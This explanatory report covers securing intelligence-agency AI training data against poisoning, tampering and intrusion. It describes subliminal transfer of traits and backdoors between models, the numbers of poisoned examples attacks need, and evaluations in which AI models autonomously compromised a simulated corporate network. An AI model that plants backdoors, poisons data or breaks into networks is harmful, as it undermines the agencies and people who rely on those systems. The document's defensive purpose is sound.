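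Researchers told one model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Software discarded any answer that wasn't purely numerical. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told to love owls had no comparable effect.

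A harmful trait could pass in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher model on insecure computer code, which made it give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. Student models trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with under 1 percent for the control students. When students trained on correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8 percent, and some of the answers recommended murder.

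The explanation is related to how training changes parameters. Learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters in some direction, which slightly alters all its outputs, including its numbers. A student that starts with the same parameters and learns to imitate those outputs tends to move in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small training step. In their experiments, the effect generally required teacher and student to come from the same base model. It also disappeared when the student read the numbers in a question instead of training on them, so the result doesn't suggest that retrieved documents can transmit traits this way.

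Work from 2026 confirms the effect but suggests it is less uniform. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the main result and found that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, with some models showing no effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two unrelated model families, Qwen and OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) most strongly challenges the claim that the effect is a general property of neural networks. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

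*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and abilities, not only simple preferences, can pass between models. In one test, training on unrelated data raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores one model gives another's answers during training, but only for some combinations of trait and model.

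An intelligence agency takes a risk when it uses one model to prepare data for another, as NGA's labelling contractor plans to do with AI agents. If both models come from the same foundation model, a fault in the labelling model could pass to the new one even if every label is correct. No public experiment has shown this with military labels. Using an unrelated model for labelling should greatly reduce the risk, but it would not prevent ordinary labelling mistakes.

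### Imagery models and small classified datasets

The basic mechanism applies to imagery because image classifiers also learn by reducing average error. In the work on hidden traits, Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on random noise to imitate extra outputs of a teacher model that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student became good at recognising digits without training on any pictures of them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the research from text to transfer between different kinds of data.

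The figure of 250 doesn't apply to models trained on pictures. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model trained on pictures and captions that worked 99.2 percent of the time before filtering, with 20 percent of the data poisoned. *SAGE* (2026) used 500 poisoned pictures in one standard image dataset and 250 in another. Both papers test ways of finding poison, so neither estimates the smallest number an attacker needs. The Dutch study of military vehicles found that a visible patch worked only when a substantial share of the pictures carried it.

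A trigger in a satellite image faces physical limits that a string of text doesn't. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a marking one metre wide is about three pixels across, and shadow, mud or an oblique camera angle could hide it. An attacker would probably need more poisoned examples to cover many of these conditions. A larger or naturally occurring trigger, such as a particular arrangement of vehicles, might avoid some of these problems, but that remains conjecture.

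The fine-tuning results are more relevant to an agency's small classified datasets, especially when it adapts a language model to sort or summarise reports. If ten analysts each labelled 200 reports, one disloyal analyst would control 200 of the 2,000 examples. That is more than the 50 to 90 that changed GPT-3.5's language, but fewer than the 500 needed for Qwen3-8B in a much larger dataset. The agency couldn't tell from published figures whether the attack would work on its own model, but it could find out by poisoning a test copy with a harmless behaviour and increasing the number of examples until the backdoor appeared.

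A small dataset is harder for an outsider to reach and easier to inspect. A second analyst who spent two minutes on each report could read all 2,000 in about 67 hours. At that speed, one person would need nearly 4,000 years without a break to read a billion web documents.

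## Recording where data came from and detecting changes

An analyst might read all 2,000 reports in a dataset a month before training begins. If someone changes a label during that month, the model learns from data that nobody reviewed. An agency can detect the change by computing a short code from each file's contents when the file arrives, then computing it again before training and comparing the two.

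A **cryptographic hash** is a code of this kind. SHA-256, a common method, turns data of any length, from a one-word label to a satellite image, into 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given file, so a match is very strong evidence that the file hasn't changed.

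An intruder who can edit both a file and the list of hashes can hide a change by recomputing the file's hash. A **digital signature** is a code showing that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this data. The signer creates it from the data's hash with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't sign the new hash. A certificate from a trusted authority states whose public key it is.

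### From collection to training

Suppose an agency adds the airfield picture to a training set. The table shows what happens to the picture at each step of the procedure and compares that step with the joint AI data guidance.

| Stage | What the agency does | What NSA and its partners recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software hashes the picture on arrival | Curators attach a hash to all raw data, and users discard downloads that don't match |
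| Ingestion | An official reviews the dataset and signs it | Check for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign the dataset |
| Later changes | Whoever crops or relabels the picture adds a signed entry to a log | Keep permanent changes as new entries, signed by the person who made them, in an append-only database where feasible |
| Before each training run | Software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature | Check the database's certificate when the run accesses it |
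| Failed check | Training stops and staff look for the change | Abort the run and audit the whole database |

A log entry for cropping a picture would contain the hashes of the old and new versions, a description of the change, the time and the editor's signature. Others could then check the picture's lineage. NSA and its partners limit the requirement to lasting changes, so developers need not log every picture that training software temporarily flips to add variety.

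Each hash should cover the picture, its label and its other metadata. If software hashed only the picture, someone could relabel a missile launcher as a lorry without causing a mismatch.

The guidance describes a certificate check, which is narrower than recomputing the hashes. A valid certificate identifies the database and who vouches for it, but doesn't by itself show that every record is unchanged. Recomputing the hashes takes time on a large collection. One computer reading a gigabyte a second would need about 2.3 days to hash the nearly 200 terabytes in NGA's unclassified image store, although 50 computers could finish in little more than an hour. Training software has to read every picture anyway, so it can also hash each one as it loads and stop at the first mismatch, which leaves an insider no time to swap a file between the check and its use.

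A failing disk or an unrecorded correction will stop a run just as an attack would. If this happens often, staff may override the check, as commanders reportedly overrode alerts about old target data before the Minab strike. The check is less disruptive if it identifies the record that changed. No public evidence shows how consistently intelligence agencies take any of these steps with classified training data.

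### One signature for a million records

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets one signature cover a whole dataset and still allows someone to check a single record. With four records, software first computes their hashes, h₁ to h₄. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The official signs only the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the set, the agency supplies the record with h₄ and h₁₂. The recipient hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the record is in the set and nobody has changed it.

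A dataset of 1,048,576 records, or 2²⁰, needs 20 rounds of pairing to reach a single root. The proof for one record contains one 32-byte hash from each round, so it is 640 bytes long. Without the tree, the recipient would need the hashes of all the records, about 34 megabytes. Doubling the dataset adds only 32 bytes to the proof. An agency could use such a proof to show an ally that one label comes from its approved collection without revealing any other records.

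Suppose someone changes one label from "missile launcher" to "lorry". The record's own hash changes, and so do the 20 hashes above it, including the root. The other 2,097,130 hashes in the tree stay the same. The new root doesn't match the signed one, so training stops. Software can then find the altered record by comparing the tree with a stored copy, starting at the root and following the changed hashes down 20 levels.

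The tree would also identify all the relabelled launchers that an overall accuracy score can miss, but only if they were relabelled after signing. It would not detect the same changes if a disloyal labeller made them before signing.

### Why an append-only log needs outside witnesses

Even if software refuses to delete log entries, an administrator who controls the storage may be able to rewrite the whole log and build a new hash tree over it. NSA and its partners want a signed, append-only ledger so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". For this to work, someone outside the administrator's control must keep copies of earlier signed roots. That person can then demand proof that the current log contains every earlier entry, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates, uses hash trees for this purpose.

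Outside copies also help against an attacker who replaces the current version with an unaltered old one. Suppose version 7 of a dataset labels a building as a naval barracks and version 8 corrects the label to a school. Both have valid signatures, so training software that accepts any signed version could load the mistake again. The software therefore has to check that it has the latest root.

The agency should also record the root of the dataset used in each training run. If it later learns that an informant lied, staff can use these records to find which datasets contained the informant's reports and which models were trained on them.

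### Markings and origin in the Trusted Data Format

Intelligence files also need security markings, such as "secret", and a record of the agency responsible. ODNI's published specifications for the Trusted Data Format describe a wrapper that holds these alongside the data. The wrapper uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with tags.

The basic unit is a trusted data object. It contains a payload, such as a report or picture, and one or more assertions, which are statements about the payload. A handling assertion gives the security marking, a unique identifier, the creation date and the responsible organisation. Other assertions can describe the source or the processing. Software uses each assertion's scope to determine whether it applies to the payload alone or to the whole object. A trusted data collection groups several objects and has its own handling information.

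A digital signature can bind an assertion to the payload. For the airfield picture, the signature would cover the hashes of the picture and the statement about its origin. If someone moved that statement to another picture or changed the marking from "secret" to "unclassified", the signature check would fail. The specifications allow this binding but don't require it for every assertion, so a correctly formatted file may not be protected from tampering.

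The specifications are public, but how thoroughly agencies use them for training data is not. An engineer may also save the picture without its wrapper in an ordinary training folder, which loses its markings and the record of its origin. The training record should at least keep the object's identifier and hash so that someone can find the original.

### Content Credentials for pictures and video

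Much open-source imagery begins outside government, where nobody uses the intelligence agencies' format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media organisations, developed a commercial counterpart called Content Credentials, which uses a hash to link signed records to a file. A participating camera attaches signed metadata that can include the device and the time of capture. Editing software can add a signed record of each change and refer back to the earlier credentials.

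According to the description that NSA and its partners quote, the metadata alone can't show whether content is "true", though it gives context for judging authenticity. The coalition's own principles limit the check to whether the information belongs to the file, is correctly formed and hasn't been tampered with. A genuine photograph of a wooden decoy aircraft could therefore have valid credentials.

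A camera can also sign a misleading image, even when the cryptography works as designed. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function could produce valid credentials for an image the camera had not originally taken. Nikon suspended the credential service and revoked its certificates.

Missing credentials are weak evidence of forgery. Older phones don't create them, many websites strip metadata from uploads, and a screenshot doesn't preserve the original image's credentials. A witness in a hostile country may also remove them to avoid being identified. An agency that accepted only pictures with credentials would lose much of its best open-source material.

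### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves whose key was used to approve data and that the data has not changed since, but not that the data was true when it was signed. A signature on the invented harbour depot record or the outdated Minab entry would have confirmed that the errors were unchanged.

A signature can make a bad record more persuasive if users take it as evidence of accuracy. One remedy is to sign a statement of what the reviewer did. "Received from the supplier on 3 March" and "compared with imagery taken on 3 March" deserve different levels of trust, even though both are signed with the same cryptography.

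**Stolen keys.** A thief with the private key can sign anything, and the signature will pass every check. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens and read American officials' email. Microsoft could not determine how they got the key. An agency can revoke a stolen key, but it then has to decide which older signatures to trust. This is harder if it doesn't know when the key was stolen, and the thief could also have backdated signatures to before the theft. An outside witness who recorded the log's root before the theft can show which entries already existed. Special hardware can keep the key from leaving the device, but an intruder who controls the connected computer may still be able to send the device false data to sign.

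**Missing metadata.** Hashes and signatures can reveal whether metadata has changed, but they can't supply information that nobody recorded, such as when a picture was taken. NSA and its partners recommend checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training, and filling gaps from reference data or trusted outside sources. A date inferred from shadows or new buildings may be useful, but the record should label it as an inference and name the method. Otherwise the next user will mistake it for the camera's timestamp.

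**Live web pages.** A news site may change its front page every few minutes, so there is no permanent original to check a later download against. An agency can save its own copy, hash it and record the time. This proves what its software received, which may differ from what other visitors saw, because a website can recognise a collector and send it a special version. Collecting the page from several unrelated networks makes this harder. None of these steps establishes whether the story on the page is true.

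**Deletion.** An append-only log, whose entries can't be deleted, conflicts with rules that require an agency to destroy data, such as some information about its country's citizens. An agency may also need to remove a classified report that staff put into a system not cleared to hold it. NSA and its partners recommend append-only databases where feasible but accept that older material may have to be deleted.

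A common solution is to store the records outside the log and put their hashes in it. Staff can then destroy a record and add a signed log entry giving the date and reason. The tree still works because it needs only the hash. However, someone may be able to work out a short record from its hash. If a deleted record contained one of 10,000 possible names, they could hash every name and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided that staff destroy the number along with the record.

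### Quantum-resistant signatures

Most signatures in use depend on the difficulty of one of two mathematical problems. The problem is splitting a very large number into its prime factors for RSA, and reversing a calculation with points on a curve for elliptic-curve signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both and derive a private key from the public one. The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such computers.

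NSA and its partners recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets in May 2025. The main replacement for current signature algorithms is ML-DSA, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It depends on problems involving lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). An executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030.

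At the strength NSA requires for national security systems, a signature made with the new ML-DSA algorithm takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for one made with the elliptic curve P-384. Signing 1,048,576 records separately would add about 4.9 gigabytes, but with a hash tree the agency needs only one signature for the whole set.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Quantum computers are no longer the only reason to move quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

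The companies had already told the US government, and on 2 December NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. NSA also issued a calmer public message with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, they said the discoveries affect some cryptography in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

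Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that NSA did not specify which systems were affected, so outside specialists have looked for clues in its technical advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than experts thought. NSA told operators to look for those curves but still accepted the larger P-384 curve and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. The security consultancy Latacora considers this reading probable in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026).

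Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices could have appeared without any new attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Hurst's objection is a good reason not to treat the inference about 256-bit curves as fact, but Prince's advice is safer for planning, since an agency that moves from a small curve to RSA may have to move again.

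Several other results from 2026 are easy to confuse with the undisclosed weaknesses:

- **Lattices.** Otto linked NSA's warning to Anthropic's papers on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the two are unrelated. The improvement in the papers appears on much larger problems than ML-DSA uses, Latacora explains, and is not a practical break. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards. Anthropic itself is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, according to Otto.
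- **HAWK.** In July Anthropic described an AI-assisted attack that halves the effective key size of this post-quantum signature scheme. Halving a 128-bit key would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK was a candidate for standardisation, so the attack exposed the weakness before NIST had approved it.
- **Short RSA keys.** A researcher used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help factor an 896-bit RSA number in September, but 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of ordinary computers, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In November Google DeepMind's agents made it cheaper to forge signatures with 1,024-bit keys, as Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported. One forgery still takes about four billion requests, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной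 подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

### Re-signing old archives

None of these findings is evidence that anyone has forged a signature on an intelligence archive or that hashes have failed. In the passage Valsorda quotes, the methods NSA told operators to list concern signatures, certificates and key exchange. An agency that has kept a trustworthy copy of an archive's root can still use the hash tree to detect changes, even if the signature algorithm breaks.

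The danger is greatest for an archive whose signature is the only evidence of its age and origin. Suppose an attacker learns in 2030 to forge the signatures an agency used in 2026. The attacker could alter a training set, build a new tree and sign its root with a 2026 date. The forgery couldn't change a model that finished training in 2026, but it could corrupt the next model that trains on the archive. Secret messages face a different threat, because an enemy can copy them now and decrypt them later.

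An agency can prevent this by re-signing its archives before such forgeries become practical. It would build a new hash tree over the data, the old signatures and their dates, then sign the root with ML-DSA. Staff should first compare the archive with a copy kept elsewhere, or they could put a valid new signature on data that someone has already changed. Archives signed with 1,024-bit RSA should come first, followed by those that use 256-bit elliptic curves.

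Checking software must then stop accepting the old signatures on their own. If it accepts either kind, an attacker can ignore ML-DSA and forge the weaker one. Valsorda notes that authentication in general is secure only once no vulnerable key remains trusted. For records that must last decades, an agency could also require a second signature from SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies on hash functions instead of lattices. An attacker would then have to break both schemes to forge the archive's approval. NSA's current rules don't approve SLH-DSA for national security systems, so a classified archive would need an exception.

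## Protecting the networks, storage and people that handle the data

A signature check can reveal that someone has altered a dataset, but staff then have to stop training and find a clean copy, so agencies also try to keep people and software from altering the data. They use several layers of protection, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. NSA and its partners recommend most of the inner layers in their joint guidance, though outsiders can't see how consistently agencies apply them to classified training data.

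| Layer, from the outside in | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classified networks | Attacks that need a connection to the internet | Anything that staff carry or send across |
| Inspected transfer points | Malware and disguised files coming in, marked secrets going out | False content in a well-formed file |
| Identity checks on every request | An intruder on one machine who tries to reach others | Anyone using a valid account |
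| Access by clearance and need | Staff outside the project | Staff on the project |
| Encryption | Theft of a disk or tapping of a cable | Changes by anyone whose software holds the key |
| Isolated processing | Interference by other programs or administrators during training | Bad data that arrived by the approved route |
| Logging | Nothing directly, though it helps staff trace a change | Changes that nobody reviews |
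| Secure deletion | Recovery of data from old drives | Copies elsewhere, and whatever a model has learned |

### Separate networks and the points between them

The US military and intelligence agencies run separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified material, SIPRNet carries material classified up to secret, and JWICS, which DIA runs, carries top-secret intelligence. Someone on the public internet ordinarily can't reach a computer on JWICS.

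People can still carry an attack across the gap. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread through both unclassified and classified systems at Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed this two years later and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

Classified networks need new imagery, news and software updates from outside, so agencies can't ban transfers completely. They use **cross-domain solutions**, guarded connections that inspect data as it passes between networks of different classification. NSA sets the requirements for the solutions that protect national security systems.

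Suppose a team wants to train a vehicle-recognition model on 200,000 captioned photographs from the web. One shows a missile launcher but is captioned "crane lorry". Software collects the photographs on an unclassified network, hashes each one with its caption and sends the set to the transfer point.

A typical transfer point first checks that each file is an allowed type and that its contents match that type, so nobody can disguise a program as a picture. Antivirus software then scans the files. The system may also decode each picture into plain pixels and save them as a new file, which discards any malicious code hidden in the original file's structure. The system also checks that each caption is ordinary text of a permitted length. The files may then cross a data diode, a cable with a light transmitter on the unclassified side and only a receiver on the classified side, so no data can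 travel back.

Rebuilding the picture changes its hash and may strip its capture time and Content Credentials. The transfer software therefore has to log the change like any other edit and carry the metadata across separately, or the top-secret copy will have no verifiable link to the picture the team collected.

The picture of the launcher, falsely captioned "crane lorry", passes every step. Malware has to make a computer do something it shouldn't, so a filter can look for suspicious code or a malformed file. The caption is ordinary text that does nothing to the computer storing it, and it is wrong only because of what the picture shows. Content screening before training has to catch the error, which requires some way of recognising the vehicle. Hidden instructions to a model can also pass a malware filter because they too are ordinary text.

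### Secret data is not necessarily sound data

Two classic models of computer security help explain why a top-secret network accepts the false caption so readily. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the first for the US Air Force in the 1970s to protect secrecy. Under its rules, users can't read data above their clearance, and a program working with secret data can't write to anywhere less secret. Data can therefore move up from unclassified to top secret but not down.

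Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects integrity by reversing both rules. A program that handles trusted data can't read less trusted data, and a less trusted program can't write to a more trusted location.

Classification rules follow the Bell-LaPadula model, which lets open-source photographs move up to a top-secret cluster because this reveals no secrets. Under Biba's rules the cluster couldn't read them, which would exclude most open-source material. A workable compromise is to give each dataset two labels, one for its secrecy and one for how thoroughly someone has checked it, and to let only a named reviewer raise the second. The photographs would then arrive on the top-secret network marked "unreviewed". Without that second label, staff may assume the data is reliable because it is on a top-secret network, although its location only determines who can read it.

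### Inside the classified network

**Zero trust** is a way of building systems in which no computer is treated as safe merely because it is on the right network. Each time a user or program asks for data, software checks its identity, its device and its permissions. When the training cluster requests the photographs, it gets permission to read them for that job but not to change them. An intruder who took over an office computer on the same network would face a new check at every other system. The Pentagon's deadline for reaching its target level of zero trust is the end of fiscal year 2027.

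An agency that checks every request can still admit the wrong person if the system that establishes identities has a fault. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using AI models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including a previously unknown configuration error in its cloud that let attackers impersonate other users.

Analysts also need a work-related reason to open a project's files, even if they have a top-secret clearance. NSA and its partners add that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. This caution is sensible because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's answers, which is called model inversion. If a model were trained on both open photographs and secret reports, its output would normally be secret, even if it were only a suggested caption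 for one of the photographs.

The guidance describes some ways to share data without revealing all of it. Masking replaces names and other sensitive details with realistic made-up ones that keep the overall patterns. Federated learning trains models at several sites and combines the results, so the sites don't have to pool their data. This could suit agencies whose records are on separate networks, but it makes poisoning harder to find, since the people combining the results can't read the data each site trained on.

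Encryption protects the photographs stored on disks and sent over cables. NSA and its partners recommend AES-256, a cipher with 256-bit keys. The best quantum method known would reduce a search for the key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. Two computers have to agree on a key before they can send encrypted data, and they often use elliptic curves to do so. An eavesdropper who broke that exchange could read the data without attacking AES.

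Encrypting data doesn't always protect it from changes. With some common forms of disk encryption, an intruder who can't read a label can still scramble it undetected. Authenticated encryption adds a code that exposes such changes.

A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, which exposes the data to whoever controls the machine. A **secure enclave** is a protected area of a computer that other programs and even the machine's administrator cannot access. Before the agency releases the key to the photographs, the chip signs a hash of the software it is running, so the agency can confirm that it is the approved training program. In 2025 academic researchers extracted keys from enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000, but they needed physical access to the server. Guards at the building's entrance reduce the risk of such an attack by outsiders, but not by people who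 work there.

The agency should log who reads the data as well as who changes it. If someone later discovers a false label, investigators can use the log to find which account entered it and what else that account changed. When the project ends, staff have to erase the drives before reusing or discarding them. They can overwrite the data or, if they encrypted it from the start, destroy the key, which quickly makes the whole drive unreadable.

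### People with permission to change the data

None of these layers stops a disloyal labeller, because changing labels is part of the job. NSA and its partners tell organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment it is acquired. Vetting helps, but it mostly examines a person's past and can't predict a later grievance, debt or approach from a foreign service. An outsider who steals a labeller's password gains the same powers.

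One of the best-documented cases of an insider falsifying labels comes from a crime laboratory. Annie Dookhan, a Massachusetts state chemist, reported samples as illegal drugs without testing them and sometimes contaminated samples to get a positive result. She also forged colleagues' initials on laboratory records. She pleaded guilty in 2013, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases. Colleagues had noticed that she processed far more samples than anyone else, but the laboratory was slow to act. An image labeller has similar power, because other people rely on the category without looking at the object again.

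Insiders can also destroy data. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged two brothers over the deletion of about 96 databases of government information, allegedly soon after a federal contractor fired them. A deleted database is easy to notice and staff may be able to restore it from a backup, but a subtle false edit can go unnoticed until every backup contains it.

**Two-person approval** means a change takes effect only after a second person agrees to it. The NSA announced such a rule for system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied large numbers of secret files. The method also works against tampering. Software should choose the second person at random, because two friends could otherwise approve each other's edits. Each person should sign with a separate key, because that signature is much harder to forge than initials.

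With thousands of edits a week, approval can become a formality, so carefully checking a smaller number may work better. If reviewers re-examine a random 10 percent of edits and recognise every false one they see, an insider who makes 50 false edits has about a 0.5 percent chance of escaping detection (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), while one who makes only five has a 59 percent chance. Random checks therefore work well against poisoning that takes many examples, but poorly against a single false entry in a target database, so every change that could affect a strike needs a careful check.

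**Separation of duties** prevents one person from controlling a whole process. The people who label the training pictures shouldn't label the test pictures, since they could put the same error in both. Database administrators shouldn't control the logs, and whoever approves a dataset shouldn't be able to edit it afterwards.

Managers can also look for unusual patterns in each person's edits. Suppose honest labellers mistake 2 percent of missile launchers for lorries, or 10 in every 500, and a disloyal labeller raises the rate to 3 percent, or 15 in every 500. About 8 percent of honest labellers would make 15 or more mistakes by chance. In a team of 20, one or two honest labellers would typically look just as suspicious as the disloyal one.

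After 5,000 launchers, an honest labeller would average 100 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 10, while the disloyal one would make about 150. Chance would almost never produce that gap, so managers should keep running totals instead of judging each batch separately. But by then the disloyal labeller would have planted about 50 false labels, as many as some of the published fine-tuning attacks needed, so the review has to take place before the model trains on them.

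### AI-driven intrusion in 2026

Outsiders have usually needed skill and patience to get through several layers of security and gain an insider's powers. AI models now reduce the need for both, though one of the best-known claims about these models is hard to interpret.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that an AI tool, Anthropic's Mythos model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads NSA and US Cyber Command. Rudd was not there to confirm it. The committee's hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists only witnesses from a trade association and three research organisations.

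An anonymous US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and it found some vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later said it would be a mistake to take the quote literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

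These accounts don't establish whether the testers started inside the classified networks, so Warner's statement is poor evidence that an outsider could reach them from the internet. Even the official's version is worrying, because it means highly secure systems contained faults that a model could find within hours.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides better evidence. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6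 Astra. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated controls, but no security team was watching it. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold but no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The results therefore don't show that a model could break in from outside or avoid detection. AISI still regards them as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

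The foothold makes the test more relevant to a classified network, because an attacker with one infected laptop inside, or one disloyal employee, might start from a similar position. If inner layers can fail in less than a day when nobody is watching, a weekly review of the logs is too slow. Agencies need people or software that can cut off a suspicious account within minutes.

Network separation should still help against an AI intruder, which would need either a two-way connection to a model outside or access to a model on the classified network. Installing a capable model on that network partly removes this obstacle for an insider, so the agency should limit the model's permissions as strictly as a person's. A fast intruder might also take over both accounts in a two-person approval. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key makes that harder.

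Adversaries may not have to wait long for similar models without safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that the smaller gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger advances made since February 2026.

Most known attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic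 means such as reusing exposed credentials. Agencies can therefore prevent many attacks by removing old passwords and installing updates promptly.

### The cost of isolation and tight access

Isolated networks are harder to patch quickly. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A classified network already meets the first part of that advice, but each patch has to go through the transfer point, and administrators may need to test it again on the other side. A known fault can therefore remain exploitable for longer by anyone who gets in. For older systems that are hard to modernise, IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommends stronger isolation and detection while owners plan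 longer-term upgrades.

Corrections to data face the same delay. Suppose the website corrects "crane lorry" to "missile launcher". If the team transfers new data once a week, review takes three days and the model retrains every 30 days, the correction could take 40 days to reach the model.

A correction made on the top-secret network may never reach the unclassified team. An analyst might recognise the launcher from a secret report, but telling the team could reveal that the agency has the report. The team would then keep the false caption and might send it up again with the next transfer, overwriting the analyst's correction. To prevent this, the agency needs to keep a separate list of corrections on the top-secret network and have software reapply them after every transfer.

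Restricting access also reduces the number of people who might notice an error. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of spotting and reporting a mistake, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99 percent with 500 readers but only 18 percent with 20. But more readers also means more people who could steal the data. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, leaked about 250,000 diplomatic cables that were available through SIPRNet. The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from the network, which also cut off honest readers.

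An agency can let many cleared people see its data labels but allow only a few to edit them. It can also give every reader a simple way to report a doubt. Those reports have to reach someone who can change the official record, which the analyst's note about the school in Minab did not.

Staff may also avoid a system that is too restrictive. Captain Daniel Rogers, who described the Coast Guard's uploads to ChatGPT, warned that staff are "going to do it on their own" if the service doesn't build security into its people and processes as well as its technology, according to GovCIO Media. An agency's access controls and logs can't protect data that its staff have already moved to an outside service.

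## Screening data before training

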